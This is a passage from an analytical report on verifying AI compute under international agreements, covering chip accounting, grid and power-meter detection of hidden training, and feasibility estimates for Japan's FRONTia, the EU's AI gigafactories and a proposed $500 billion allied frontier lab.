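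An imaginary country declares 200,000 H100e at eight sites. Inspectors visit all eight and find exactly 200,000, and they have watched the country scrap another 20,000. The analyst estimates from trade data and guesses about smuggling that the country has acquired between 240,000 and 400,000. It could therefore have 20,000 to 180,000 undeclared H100e, even though its declaration about the eight sites was accurate. More careful inspections of those sites wouldn't narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty is in the total supply. If chipmakers then open their records and narrow the total to between 240,000 and 250,000, at most 30,000 could be undeclared.

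The usual formula gives the largest training run these chips could carry out. H100e measures 8-bit speed, so each one can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, each H100e would perform 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP in nine months, which is about the longest worthwhile run.

| What the analyst has | Undeclared H100e | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | No upper limit | No upper limit |
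| Inspections and a rough supply estimate | 20,000 to 180,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^27 |
| Inspections and good production records | 20,000 to 30,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 to 5.5 × 10^26 |

With the rough estimate, the country could secretly carry out a run two and a half times as large as the central estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but with good records it could do little more than match Grok 4. These are upper limits because they assume that every missing chip works and is used in the same run. Many missing chips may be broken, in storage, or owned by small companies that nobody counted.

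Satellite images can lower the limit further. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, 180,000 H100s would draw 270 megawatts, so they would be hard to hide at one site. If the images show no undeclared site of that size, a hidden program would have to be smaller or spread its training across several sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply similar reasoning to the whole world. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

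An error in the total can easily be as large as this remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had double-counted some chips owned by the cloud company Oracle. The correction removed about a million H100e, or 5 percent of its world total. The difference between two large estimates is therefore likely to be much less certain than either estimate.

### Searching the grid for undeclared sites

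Parshall asked whether electricity data could be used to find undeclared chips in the United States, even in very small groups. The smallest group in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would allow without registration. With servers and cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 average American homes.

The method uses each customer's average load and load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night, so their load factor is around 0.5. Chips that train a model around the clock have a load factor close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, so inspectors could visit nearly all buildings that exceed both thresholds. Utilities could calculate both figures from customers' meters, or from monitors on the roughly 200,000 feeder lines that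 carry power from substations into neighborhoods.

Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites that drew roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent.

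At the other extreme, Parshall calculated that completing a run of 10^27 FLOP at one site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 megawatts, assuming 40 percent utilization. That is more than three times the 10 megawatts above which a site is easy to find by satellite. The calculation uses the H100's 8-bit speed. In 16-bit precision, the run would need about 40,000 H100s and 64 megawatts, so the site would be even easier to find.

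The two-year limit is the longest run worth starting, which depends on how fast AI is improving. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI:

longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in methods + growth in spending)

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors. Parshall assumes that an international agreement has slowed growth to 6 percent, 50 percent and 3 percent a year, which gives a sum of 0.49 and a limit of about two years. At today's faster rates, the limit is about four and a half months, which would halve the largest runs in the imaginary country above. To finish 10^27 FLOP in that time, a secret program would need about 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power. A large run is therefore harder to hide while AI is improving quickly, because it has to finish sooner.

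A run spread over many small sites is more difficult to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use so much power that grid data alone couldn't reveal a 16-chip group there, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. The chance that they miss every hidden group is:

chance of missing all = (1 − hidden groups ÷ possible sites)^visits

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 groups. Inspectors would have to make about 2,700 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need ten times as many groups, so detecting it would take only about 270 visits a year, but detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 24,000. Under less favorable assumptions about where the groups are, detection would take about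 6,700 visits a year for 10^26 FLOP and about 40,000 for 10^25.

For all these figures, the study assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. It also leaves out power produced off the grid and assumes that the grid data are trustworthy. Trusting the data is reasonable for a government searching for illegal projects in its own country. A foreign analyst who suspects the government itself would need its permission to see the data and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them. According to the draft treaty, electricity data are less sensitive than other intelligence, so states will probably share them more readily.

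### What a power meter shows at a declared site

At a declared site, verifiers need to find out what the chips are doing. During a large training run, power draw rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve users have no such steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for the training rhythm in readings from a meter on the site's power supply. The rhythm of a real run drifts, for instance when chips overheat, so the program tracks it from moment to moment instead of looking for a fixed frequency.

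The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. From five-minute recordings, the detection program identified at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a main training run. At that rate, a site with no main training run would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined results over a longer time, which reduced the chance of any false alarm to about 0.1 percent per run. With this stricter test, the program caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day, even when the operator used the most effective disguise the researchers found. In a small experiment, that disguise also required 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model.

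These results come from simulated power data, because measurements from whole data centers are mostly secret. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but had to construct their own model of chips serving users. Other equipment whose power use follows a similar pattern can also trigger the alarm. The program detects that a site is training something but doesn't measure how large the run is, which matters if an agreement allows small runs.

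The same researchers tested whether power could measure the amount of computation, and the results were much less encouraging. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a declared machine could do without its total energy use looking suspicious. Very different amounts of computation can produce the same energy reading because operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On one Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25 across number formats and data, and by a factor of two even within one 16-bit format.

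Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The fraction can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some formats than in others. This worst case assumes that everything favors the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice, but the researchers also constructed a case that hides at least 0.41 of that capacity. If the verifier has much more information, for example because it can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit falls to as little as 0.059.

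Suppose these fractions also hold for a site with 100,000 H100s. At full 16-bit speed, the site could perform 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and a declared training run at 40 percent utilization would use 3.4 × 10^26 of that. A hidden fraction of 0.41 would be another 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the declared run. With the best additional information, the hidden part could be at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Actual training would get less out of the hidden capacity, because no run keeps its chips at full speed.

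Power readings can suggest that a site is training a model when it claims to be doing something else, but they can't show by themselves that a declared run is the only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these readings with other evidence, such as records of the data passing between chips and signs that the declared work is running more slowly than it should.

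### Skill, algorithms and intent

Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show whether the state has people who can use them, or how good its algorithms are. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the imaginary country's 30,000 undeclared H100e could in two years produce a model that would take nine times as many today. An upper limit that is reassuring now may therefore not be later, even if the country never acquires another chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a measure stops working. Of the proposals they reviewed, four set a maximum size for training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Completing a run in 100 days at 8-bit precision would take 150,000 H100s at the highest of these limits and about 150 at the lowest. Satellites can easily find a site with 150,000 chips, but 150 would fit in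 an ordinary building.

Intent is even harder to observe. An inspection shows what the state is doing and what it could do, but not what it plans to do. Continuous monitoring can reveal a change of plan sooner than an inspection can, but only after the state has begun to act on it.

### How verification changes bargaining

Verification can make threats and promises more credible because it addresses the problem Fearon described, that states know their own strength and have reasons to misstate it. Suppose a government says it will train its own model on 100,000 chips unless it gets access to an American model. If it lets inspectors in and they count 100,000 powered chips, the threat becomes much more believable, whereas a count of 15,000 would show that the government was bluffing.

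A bluffing government will therefore refuse inspections, but an honest one may also refuse, to protect its secrets. Suppose 20 of every 100 governments that make such a threat could carry it out, and that 10 of those 20 would refuse inspections, as would 76 of the other 80. Then 10 of the 86 that refuse are capable, so a refusal lowers the probability that a government is capable from 20 to about 12 percent. If inspections revealed less unrelated information, honest governments would have fewer reasons to refuse, and a refusal would be stronger evidence of a bluff.

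A strong state can prove that it is able to carry out a large training run by opening a single site, and it can keep its other sites secret. Proving that it has no secret program is much harder, because it has to account for every chip in the country. Iraq could not do this for its missiles.

A weak state with one supplier is in the best position to prove restraint. If Nvidia's records show that the state received 12,000 H100s and inspectors find 11,800, the missing 200 could perform at most about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in nine months. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3, so even this state could prove only that any secret program was far below the frontier, not that it had none.

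Whether an agreement deters cheating depends on more than the chance of detection. By Parshall's reasoning, a state gains by cheating if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If secretly training a model would be worth $10 billion and the penalty is $5 billion, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is at least two-thirds. A 95 percent chance deters cheating only if the gain is less than 19 times the penalty. A government that believes a frontier model would decide its future may think the gain is far larger, so deterring it might require near-certain detection or the threat of a much heavier penalty from other states.

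Verification also reveals secrets. An enemy can use a list of data centers to choose targets, and rerunning jobs exposes code and data. For a state like Japan in 1904, whose strength depended on the enemy not knowing its plans, the harm from disclosure could outweigh the benefits of the agreement. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing that two rivals are closely matched can make both less careful.

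Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could confirm the chip was following the rules without disclosing its work. In 2024 they thought developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to trust a chip's own readings did not yet exist.

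Until such devices exist, governments have to choose between revealing more than they would like and agreeing to less. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the rules the United States and China negotiate will largely depend on what they can verify. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but that is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors count the chips in their data centers.

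## Three programs assessed from start to finish

After estimating a program's chips, power, people and money, with or without inspections, an analyst still has to combine the estimates into one verdict. A program is feasible only if it has enough of every input. Its size is limited by the scarcest input, and it can't start until they have all arrived.

A few moderate risks of delay can make a delay very likely. Suppose a program needs four inputs, and each has an even chance of being ready by June 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is one in sixteen.

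Inputs are rarely independent, however. Suppose chips, site and staff each have an 80 percent chance of being ready on time. If they were independent, the chance that all three are on time would be 51 percent. But suppose much of the risk comes from a 15 percent chance that parliament blocks the budget and delays everything. Each input still has an 80 percent chance overall, but a 94 percent chance if the budget passes. The chance that all three are on time is then 71 percent, because many of the delays happen together. This combined chance can never be higher than the chance for the weakest input. It can be lower than the simple product if the inputs compete, for example when money spent on chips leaves too little for staff.

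It is safer to start with the shared causes and then estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Those probabilities can be multiplied, but they are still judgments, so each verdict below has a range covering what other careful analysts might conclude from the same evidence.

### Japan's FRONTia project

Japan's industry ministry, METI, launched FRONTia to develop multimodal foundation models for robots and industry. These general-purpose models handle images and other data as well as text, and companies can adapt them to their own machines. The company Noetra will train them. Davison (2026), in *Japan, Nvidia launch world's first national AI infrastructure*, reports that Noetra and Nvidia plan a system with 27,500 Rubin chips and 140 megawatts of data center capacity. Noetra will make the pretrained models broadly available to Japanese developers and companies.

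As Davison reports it, the announcement gives no site, cost or opening date, so the analyst has to supply a deadline. A fair version of the claim is "By the end of 2028, Noetra will have trained a multimodal model for robots and industry on most of these chips and released it to Japanese companies."

At 8.8 H100e per chip, the system would have about 243,000 H100e, almost the same number as the site that trained GPT-6 Astra. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization and 8-bit precision, it could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the rough central estimate for Astra. If the system were running today, it could handle a frontier-scale training run. But if Noetra finishes its model in mid-2028, the largest runs at that time will use about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP on the present trend, 13 times as much. The 90% interval for the trend puts that ratio between 9 and 18.

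Chip supply is unlikely to delay the project for long. The order is about 1 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026, and Nvidia has publicly backed the plan. A memory shortage could still delay deliveries, and the United States would have to keep allowing the exports.

The power figure fits the number of chips. At the 4.9 kilowatts per chip estimated for the Loughton site, including servers, networks and cooling, 27,500 chips need about 134 megawatts. This suggests that engineers have worked out the design, but not that a utility has promised to supply the power. Loughton had a 90-megawatt connection on paper and still may not get power until the 2030s. Until Noetra names a site with a firm connection date, power is the most likely reason for a delay.

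The cost is probably around $8 billion. Korea's budget of $290,000 per chip and Colossus 2's price of $32,000 per H100e both give about that figure. This is more than twice what the Korean state plans to spend on its entire project, so an analyst should look for spending on that scale in METI's budget and in the accounts of Noetra's partners.

Noetra's team is hard to judge without an earlier model as evidence. The team can reuse parts of Nvidia's software and its open models for language, simulation and robots, which will help. Data may be a bigger problem. A language model can learn from text on the internet, but no comparable store of recordings exists for robots and factory machines. Japanese manufacturers have much of the data Noetra needs, but they will have to agree to share it.

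The gap to the frontier matters much less for FRONTia's own aim. A model that controls a robot has to react within a fraction of a second, which favors small models. Under the same speed assumptions, the system could perform all the computation in DeepSeek-V3's training in less than five hours. Noetra would have enough compute for hundreds of experiments, and a model trained with a hundredth of the compute used at the frontier could still be the best one for Japanese factories.

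The "national AI" label is more doubtful. Japan would control the finished model, but the chips, the network and much of the software come from Nvidia. The claim to be the world's first national AI infrastructure is also hard to reconcile with the 185 government-backed projects that CNAS had counted a month earlier. Nvidia, METI and Noetra all benefit from making the project sound grand. None of them is using it as a threat, though, and they have published a precise chip count that outsiders can check later.

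There is perhaps a 70 percent chance that most of the chips will be running by mid-2028. If they are, Noetra has about an 85 percent chance of training and releasing a model by the end of that year. The overall chance of a release by then is therefore about 60 percent, with a range of 40 to 80. The chance that the model will be among the world's most capable general models is below 5 percent. A signed grid agreement for 2027 would raise the 60 percent estimate to perhaps 75 percent, while a connection date after 2028 would lower it to 20 percent or less. A published model of intermediate size would be the best evidence about the team.

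### The EU's AI gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU opened bidding for seven "AI gigafactories". *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that each would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge AI chips. However, the *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, require only the three large sites to reach 100,000. The four medium sites have to reach 75,000. In the first phase, the large sites need 40,000 and the medium ones 25,000. EuroHPC JU also counts in H100e rather than in new chips, so a large gigafactory could meet its final target with about 11,300 Rubins, barely more than Korea plans to buy.

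At full size, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100e, a little over half of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. In the first phase they would have 220,000, less than FRONTia alone.

The tender also has its own definition of an H100e. For each number format, it combines a chip's arithmetic speed with a limit that depends on its memory speed. It then takes a weighted average, in which 8-bit formats count for 37.5 percent, 16-bit formats for 35, 4-bit formats for 22.5 and a 32-bit format for 5. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it gets zero for that part. An H100 with an added 4-bit mode, twice as fast as its 8-bit mode, would count as 1.8 H100e under this formula, although it would be no faster at 8-bit training. A site could therefore meet the minimum with less training compute than the table below assumes.

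The table shows how much computation one site and several pooled fleets could perform in 100 days, at 40 percent utilization and 8-bit precision. The totals for 2026 and 2030 come from the RAND study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, whose 2030 figures include confirmed and likely plans as well as operating sites. The last column compares each run with the rough estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

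| Chips used | H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Share of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
| One large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 0.5 |
| All seven, first phase | 220,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.2 |
| All seven, full size | 600,000 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 3.2 |
| RAND's count for Europe, early 2026 | 123,000 | 8.4 × 10^26 | 0.6 |
| RAND's projection for Europe, 2030 | 3.2 million | 2.2 × 10^28 | 17 |

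A training run on a large site's first chips could finish around the start of 2029. If the trend holds, the largest runs by then will use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 200 times as much as that run. A single gigafactory is therefore not enough to match the leaders, but it is useful for training good models below the frontier and for running models for users.

#### What pooling would change

Pooling computing power across sites could support a larger training run than any single site. RAND projects that Europe's computing power will grow 26-fold by 2030, and the gigafactories account for less than a fifth of the total. If a developer could borrow even a tenth of the 3.2 million H100e for 100 days, the run would use 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times what a full-size gigafactory could do. The table doesn't include the time lost when sites exchange updates, so the real figures would be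 somewhat lower.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele stress that distributed training does not add chips. They expect it to help mainly with power and politics. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one huge one, and developers can apply to several national grids at once. Distributed training also makes power demand more flexible, which can free up grid capacity. More countries get their own data center, which makes them more willing to take part.

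The United States would still be well ahead, with at least 19.4 million H100e in 2030 by the same count. That is six times Europe's total, down from 11 times at the start of 2026. The size of the largest training run by then is hard to project. If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach about 8 × 10^29 FLOP by September 2030, six times what all 19.4 million H100e could supply in 100 days. Either growth will slow or American companies will have far more chips than RAND projects. Even with threefold growth a year, the largest run would use about five times the compute that Europe's entire fleet could supply in 100 days.

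One group of bidders plans to spread a gigafactory over several countries. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda have chosen sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and are looking for one in Sweden. Nokia would build the network between them. But the tender requires at least one site in such a project to reach 75,000 H100e by itself, so the group can't make all four sites small. The project would therefore lose part of the advantage that RAND sees in smaller sites.

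#### Power, money and customers

Power looks manageable for most of these projects. The tender requires large sites to support 150 megawatts in the second phase, about what 100,000 H100s need. The same power would support Rubin chips equivalent to around 270,000 H100s, so a site could have well under 150 megawatts and still power enough chips.

The schedule is tighter. EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027, and each winner has to open its facility within 18 months of signing its contract. The expansion has to follow within 12 months of new funding. For comparison, the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, expects a new site in northern Germany to reach 240 megawatts in 2033 (Hesse, 2026, *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*). Eighteen months is realistic only for a consortium that already has a building or a grid connection.

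Funding is a more serious problem. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, or €28–35 billion for all seven. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion, which member states must match, so 6 to 7 percent of the total is secure. Another €4 billion from the EU, again with matching funds, depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

Even the secure funding won't pay for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and the member states will buy computing time once the sites are open, so the builders have to raise the money first. The EU's share can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. To receive the advertised maximum of €1 billion, a large site would need €5.9 billion worth of computing equipment, but the whole site is estimated to cost only €4–5 billion. Most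 winners would therefore get less than the maximum.

Private investors will supply the rest only if they expect customers. Deutsche Telekom is expanding a smaller AI data center in Munich after selling out its first stage. But Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that the company's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions for a gigafactory bid because the tender promises too little use of the capacity. The tender allows large foreign cloud companies to become anchor customers, which would make the sites easier to finance. Open Future points out that the program is supposed to reduce the dominance of these same companies.

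A government or lab that wanted to train a large model would have to negotiate for the chips. The operators promise only their best efforts to provide one undivided block of capacity for such a run. The tender also does not provide a team, the input European experts disagree about most.

#### From enthusiasm to bids

In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the private sector's response to the plan "overwhelming". Expressing interest takes a company almost no effort, while a bid commits it to a site, a design and a price. In October 2026 the EU moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is by itself weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders usually wait until the last days.

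A more informative delay followed on November 5, when EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budgets and commit funds. The December deadline still applied to the large sites, which Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain support, according to Agence Europe. In November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square meters of land for a Spanish bid in Móra la Nova, as Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported. The approval is stronger evidence than an expression of interest, but the project still needs investors, chips and customers. The number of valid bids for the large sites will be the first good measure of private demand.

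Suppose each of the seven sites has an even chance of reaching its full planned size by the end of 2030. The sites all depend on the EU's next budget, on American chips and on demand for AI in Europe, so they are more likely to all succeed or all fail than if their outcomes were independent. The estimated chance that at least one reaches full size is 80 percent (range 60 to 90), and the estimated chance that all seven do is 10 percent (range 3 to 25). If the outcomes were independent, those chances would be about 99 percent and less than 1 percent. The chance that anyone trains a frontier model at one of the sites by the end of 2030 is below 5 percent.

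The estimate for all seven would rise to perhaps 25 percent if strong consortia bid for every site and the EU approved the full €4 billion. A lab's contract to train a large model at one of the sites would show that someone intends to use that site for more than ordinary cloud services.

### A $500 billion allied project

The largest of the three programs is only a proposal, which no government has adopted or committed money to. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what it would take for a group of American allies to build their own frontier model. Leicht wrote it just after the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's best models, and offers it as both a plan and a demonstration of why the plan probably won't happen.

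The analyst therefore has to test a conditional claim: "If the EU, Canada and Australia committed $500 billion in early 2027, their joint lab would train a frontier model by the end of 2030." Leicht considers these three the most likely founding members and would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. Leicht thinks no country could afford the project or resist American pressure on its own. The governments would own much of the lab, but it would work like a private company, and a senior official would represent each government.

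Leicht's costs add up to roughly the headline figure.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid and power plants | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
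| Total | $486–511 billion |

The main item pays for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e each, they equal about 7.6 million H100e, more than twice RAND's projection for all of Europe in 2030. The price is $36,000–39,000 per H100e, up to a fifth more than at Colossus 2. Leicht expects an inexperienced buyer to pay a premium, so the estimate is reasonable.

The power estimate of 5–6 gigawatts is too low for Blackwells. At Colossus 2's 850 watts per H100e and a PUE of 1.2, the project would need 7.7 gigawatts. Newer Rubin chips could provide the same compute on about 4.2 gigawatts, which would solve this problem. The electricity budget is also low, since 5.5 gigawatts at $100 per megawatt-hour costs $4.8 billion a year and Leicht allows $3 billion in all. These errors are small compared with $500 billion, and Leicht warns that the numbers may be far off.

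The project could perform 5.2 × 10^28 FLOP if it used all its chips for a single 100-day run. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of the launch. If half the chips had arrived by then and all of those were used for one run, it could reach 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, about half of what the trend implies for the largest run at the end of 2028. If half of those chips were needed for experiments, the run would reach about a quarter of the trend figure. That might be enough for a very strong team, since compute is only a rough guide to a model's quality. By the end of 2030, however, the largest run would use more than 20 times the project's maximum if the trend continued. The $500 billion might bring the project near the frontier for a while, but keeping it there would require much more money.

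#### Dependence on American chips

The coalition would start with very little computing power of its own. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated that the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100e in October 2025. Even if that count missed nine-tenths of their chips, the project would need almost ten times as many as those countries actually had.

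It would have to buy nearly all of them from Nvidia. The yearly order would be about 8 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026, so Nvidia could probably supply it. US approval for four years of sales is less certain, because the buyer's stated purpose is to end its dependence on American AI.

The effect of an export ban would depend on its date. If it came before any deliveries and the project could use only the 123,000 H100e that RAND counts in Europe, a 100-day run would be smaller than GPT-6 Astra's. If it came after a year of steady deliveries, the project would have 1.9 million H100e, enough for a run ten times as large as Astra's. The project should therefore take delivery as early as possible, even if that means paying more. Rented chips would offer less protection because the US could also restrict remote access. According to The Future Society, the US House passed a bill in January 2026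 that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against a ban. If Washington stopped chip sales, the coalition would restrict supplies that American AI companies need, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for continued sales. The coalition could succeed without winning a trade war, as long as it made selling chips look easier than stopping them.

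The two sides' threats would take effect at different speeds, though. A chip ban would stop the project's growth at once, while a ban on new EUV machines would leave existing chip factories running. Withholding HBM would hurt Nvidia much sooner, so it may be the coalition's best protection. But the main producers are Korean, and Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join the coalition.

#### Build or bargain

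Leicht argues that a country needs its own frontier model if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and allies can't rely on access to American ones. A cheaper "fast follower", which stays some months behind the leaders, would help little then, because the leaders would hide their best models and the follower couldn't learn from them. If access stayed open, countries could import the models instead.

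This leaves out short or partial cutoffs, such as the one in June. A model a year behind the frontier could keep hospitals and ministries running through such a cutoff for a small fraction of $500 billion. Leicht accepts that followers have some such uses and supports encouraging them if that doesn't require a huge joint project.

Critics of an allied frontier project (Leicht counts himself among them for now) would rather use the same supply-chain chokepoints to bargain for access to the best models. A deal could provide that access immediately, while the project would deliver nothing comparable for at least two years. A deal would also leave the coalition's leverage available for other disputes, whereas the coercion shield would use it to protect the project. But a deal is only as reliable as the government that signs it. Leicht believes the June cutoff arose from a domestic security concern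 and that Washington hardly considered its allies, in which case a contract might not have prevented it.

Leicht's case is weak here because the argument for building assumes that economic interests do not really restrain the American government, but the coercion shield works only if they do. If threats over EUV machines can secure a continued supply of chips, they might also secure access to the models, at much lower cost. The project makes most sense if Washington would resist sharing its models but tolerate chip sales, perhaps because it expected the project to fail. Leicht thinks that is possible, but it is a narrow basis for spending $500 billion.

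#### Staff and political will

The staff budget would pay for seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others, most of them from the leading American labs. Hiring them is the fastest way to acquire know-how, because they would bring their employers' methods. Leicht warns that this could stop working as the labs become more secretive. The project would also need foreign AI agents to write code and run experiments until it had its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

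Governments would have to keep paying through several elections before they saw a frontier model. To discourage members from leaving, Leicht proposes that they commit most of the money at the start and lose it if they withdraw. Putting that much money at risk would be a strong signal of intent, but it would also lead finance ministries to resist the plan.

No government has made this claim, so the usual reasons to bluff do not apply. Readers may still favor a high cost estimate if they think the idea is absurd, or a low one if they support it, but the main cost figures pass a basic check.

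American pressure could both break up the coalition and stop the chips, so each estimate here assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the governments committed the money, there might be a 60 percent chance that they would stay and keep paying for four years. If they did, there might be a 50 percent chance that Washington would allow enough chip sales. With both money and chips, the lab might have a 50 percent chance of training a frontier model by the end of 2030. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance of success once the money is committed, with a range of 5 to 30 percent. The chance that governments will commit the money is at most a few percent, so the overall probability is below 1 percent.

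Long-term US export approval for the chips would roughly double the conditional estimate, and the estimate would rise further if a group of well-known researchers left a top lab to lead the project. A second, longer cutoff would make governments more willing to pay, but it would also suggest that the US government was ready to withhold the chips.

### The three verdicts

| Program | Claim | Probability (range) | Binding constraint |
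|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTia | Noetra trains and releases a model for robots and industry by the end of 2028 | 60% (40–80%) | A powered site, then industrial data |
| EU gigafactories | At least one site reaches full size by the end of 2030 | 80% (60–90%) | Private money, which depends on customers |
| EU gigafactories | All seven sites reach full size by the end of 2030 | 10% (3–25%) | Private money and the EU's next budget |
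| Allied project (proposal only) | If governments commit $500 billion in early 2027, it trains a frontier model by the end of 2030 | 15% (5–30%) | American permission to buy chips |
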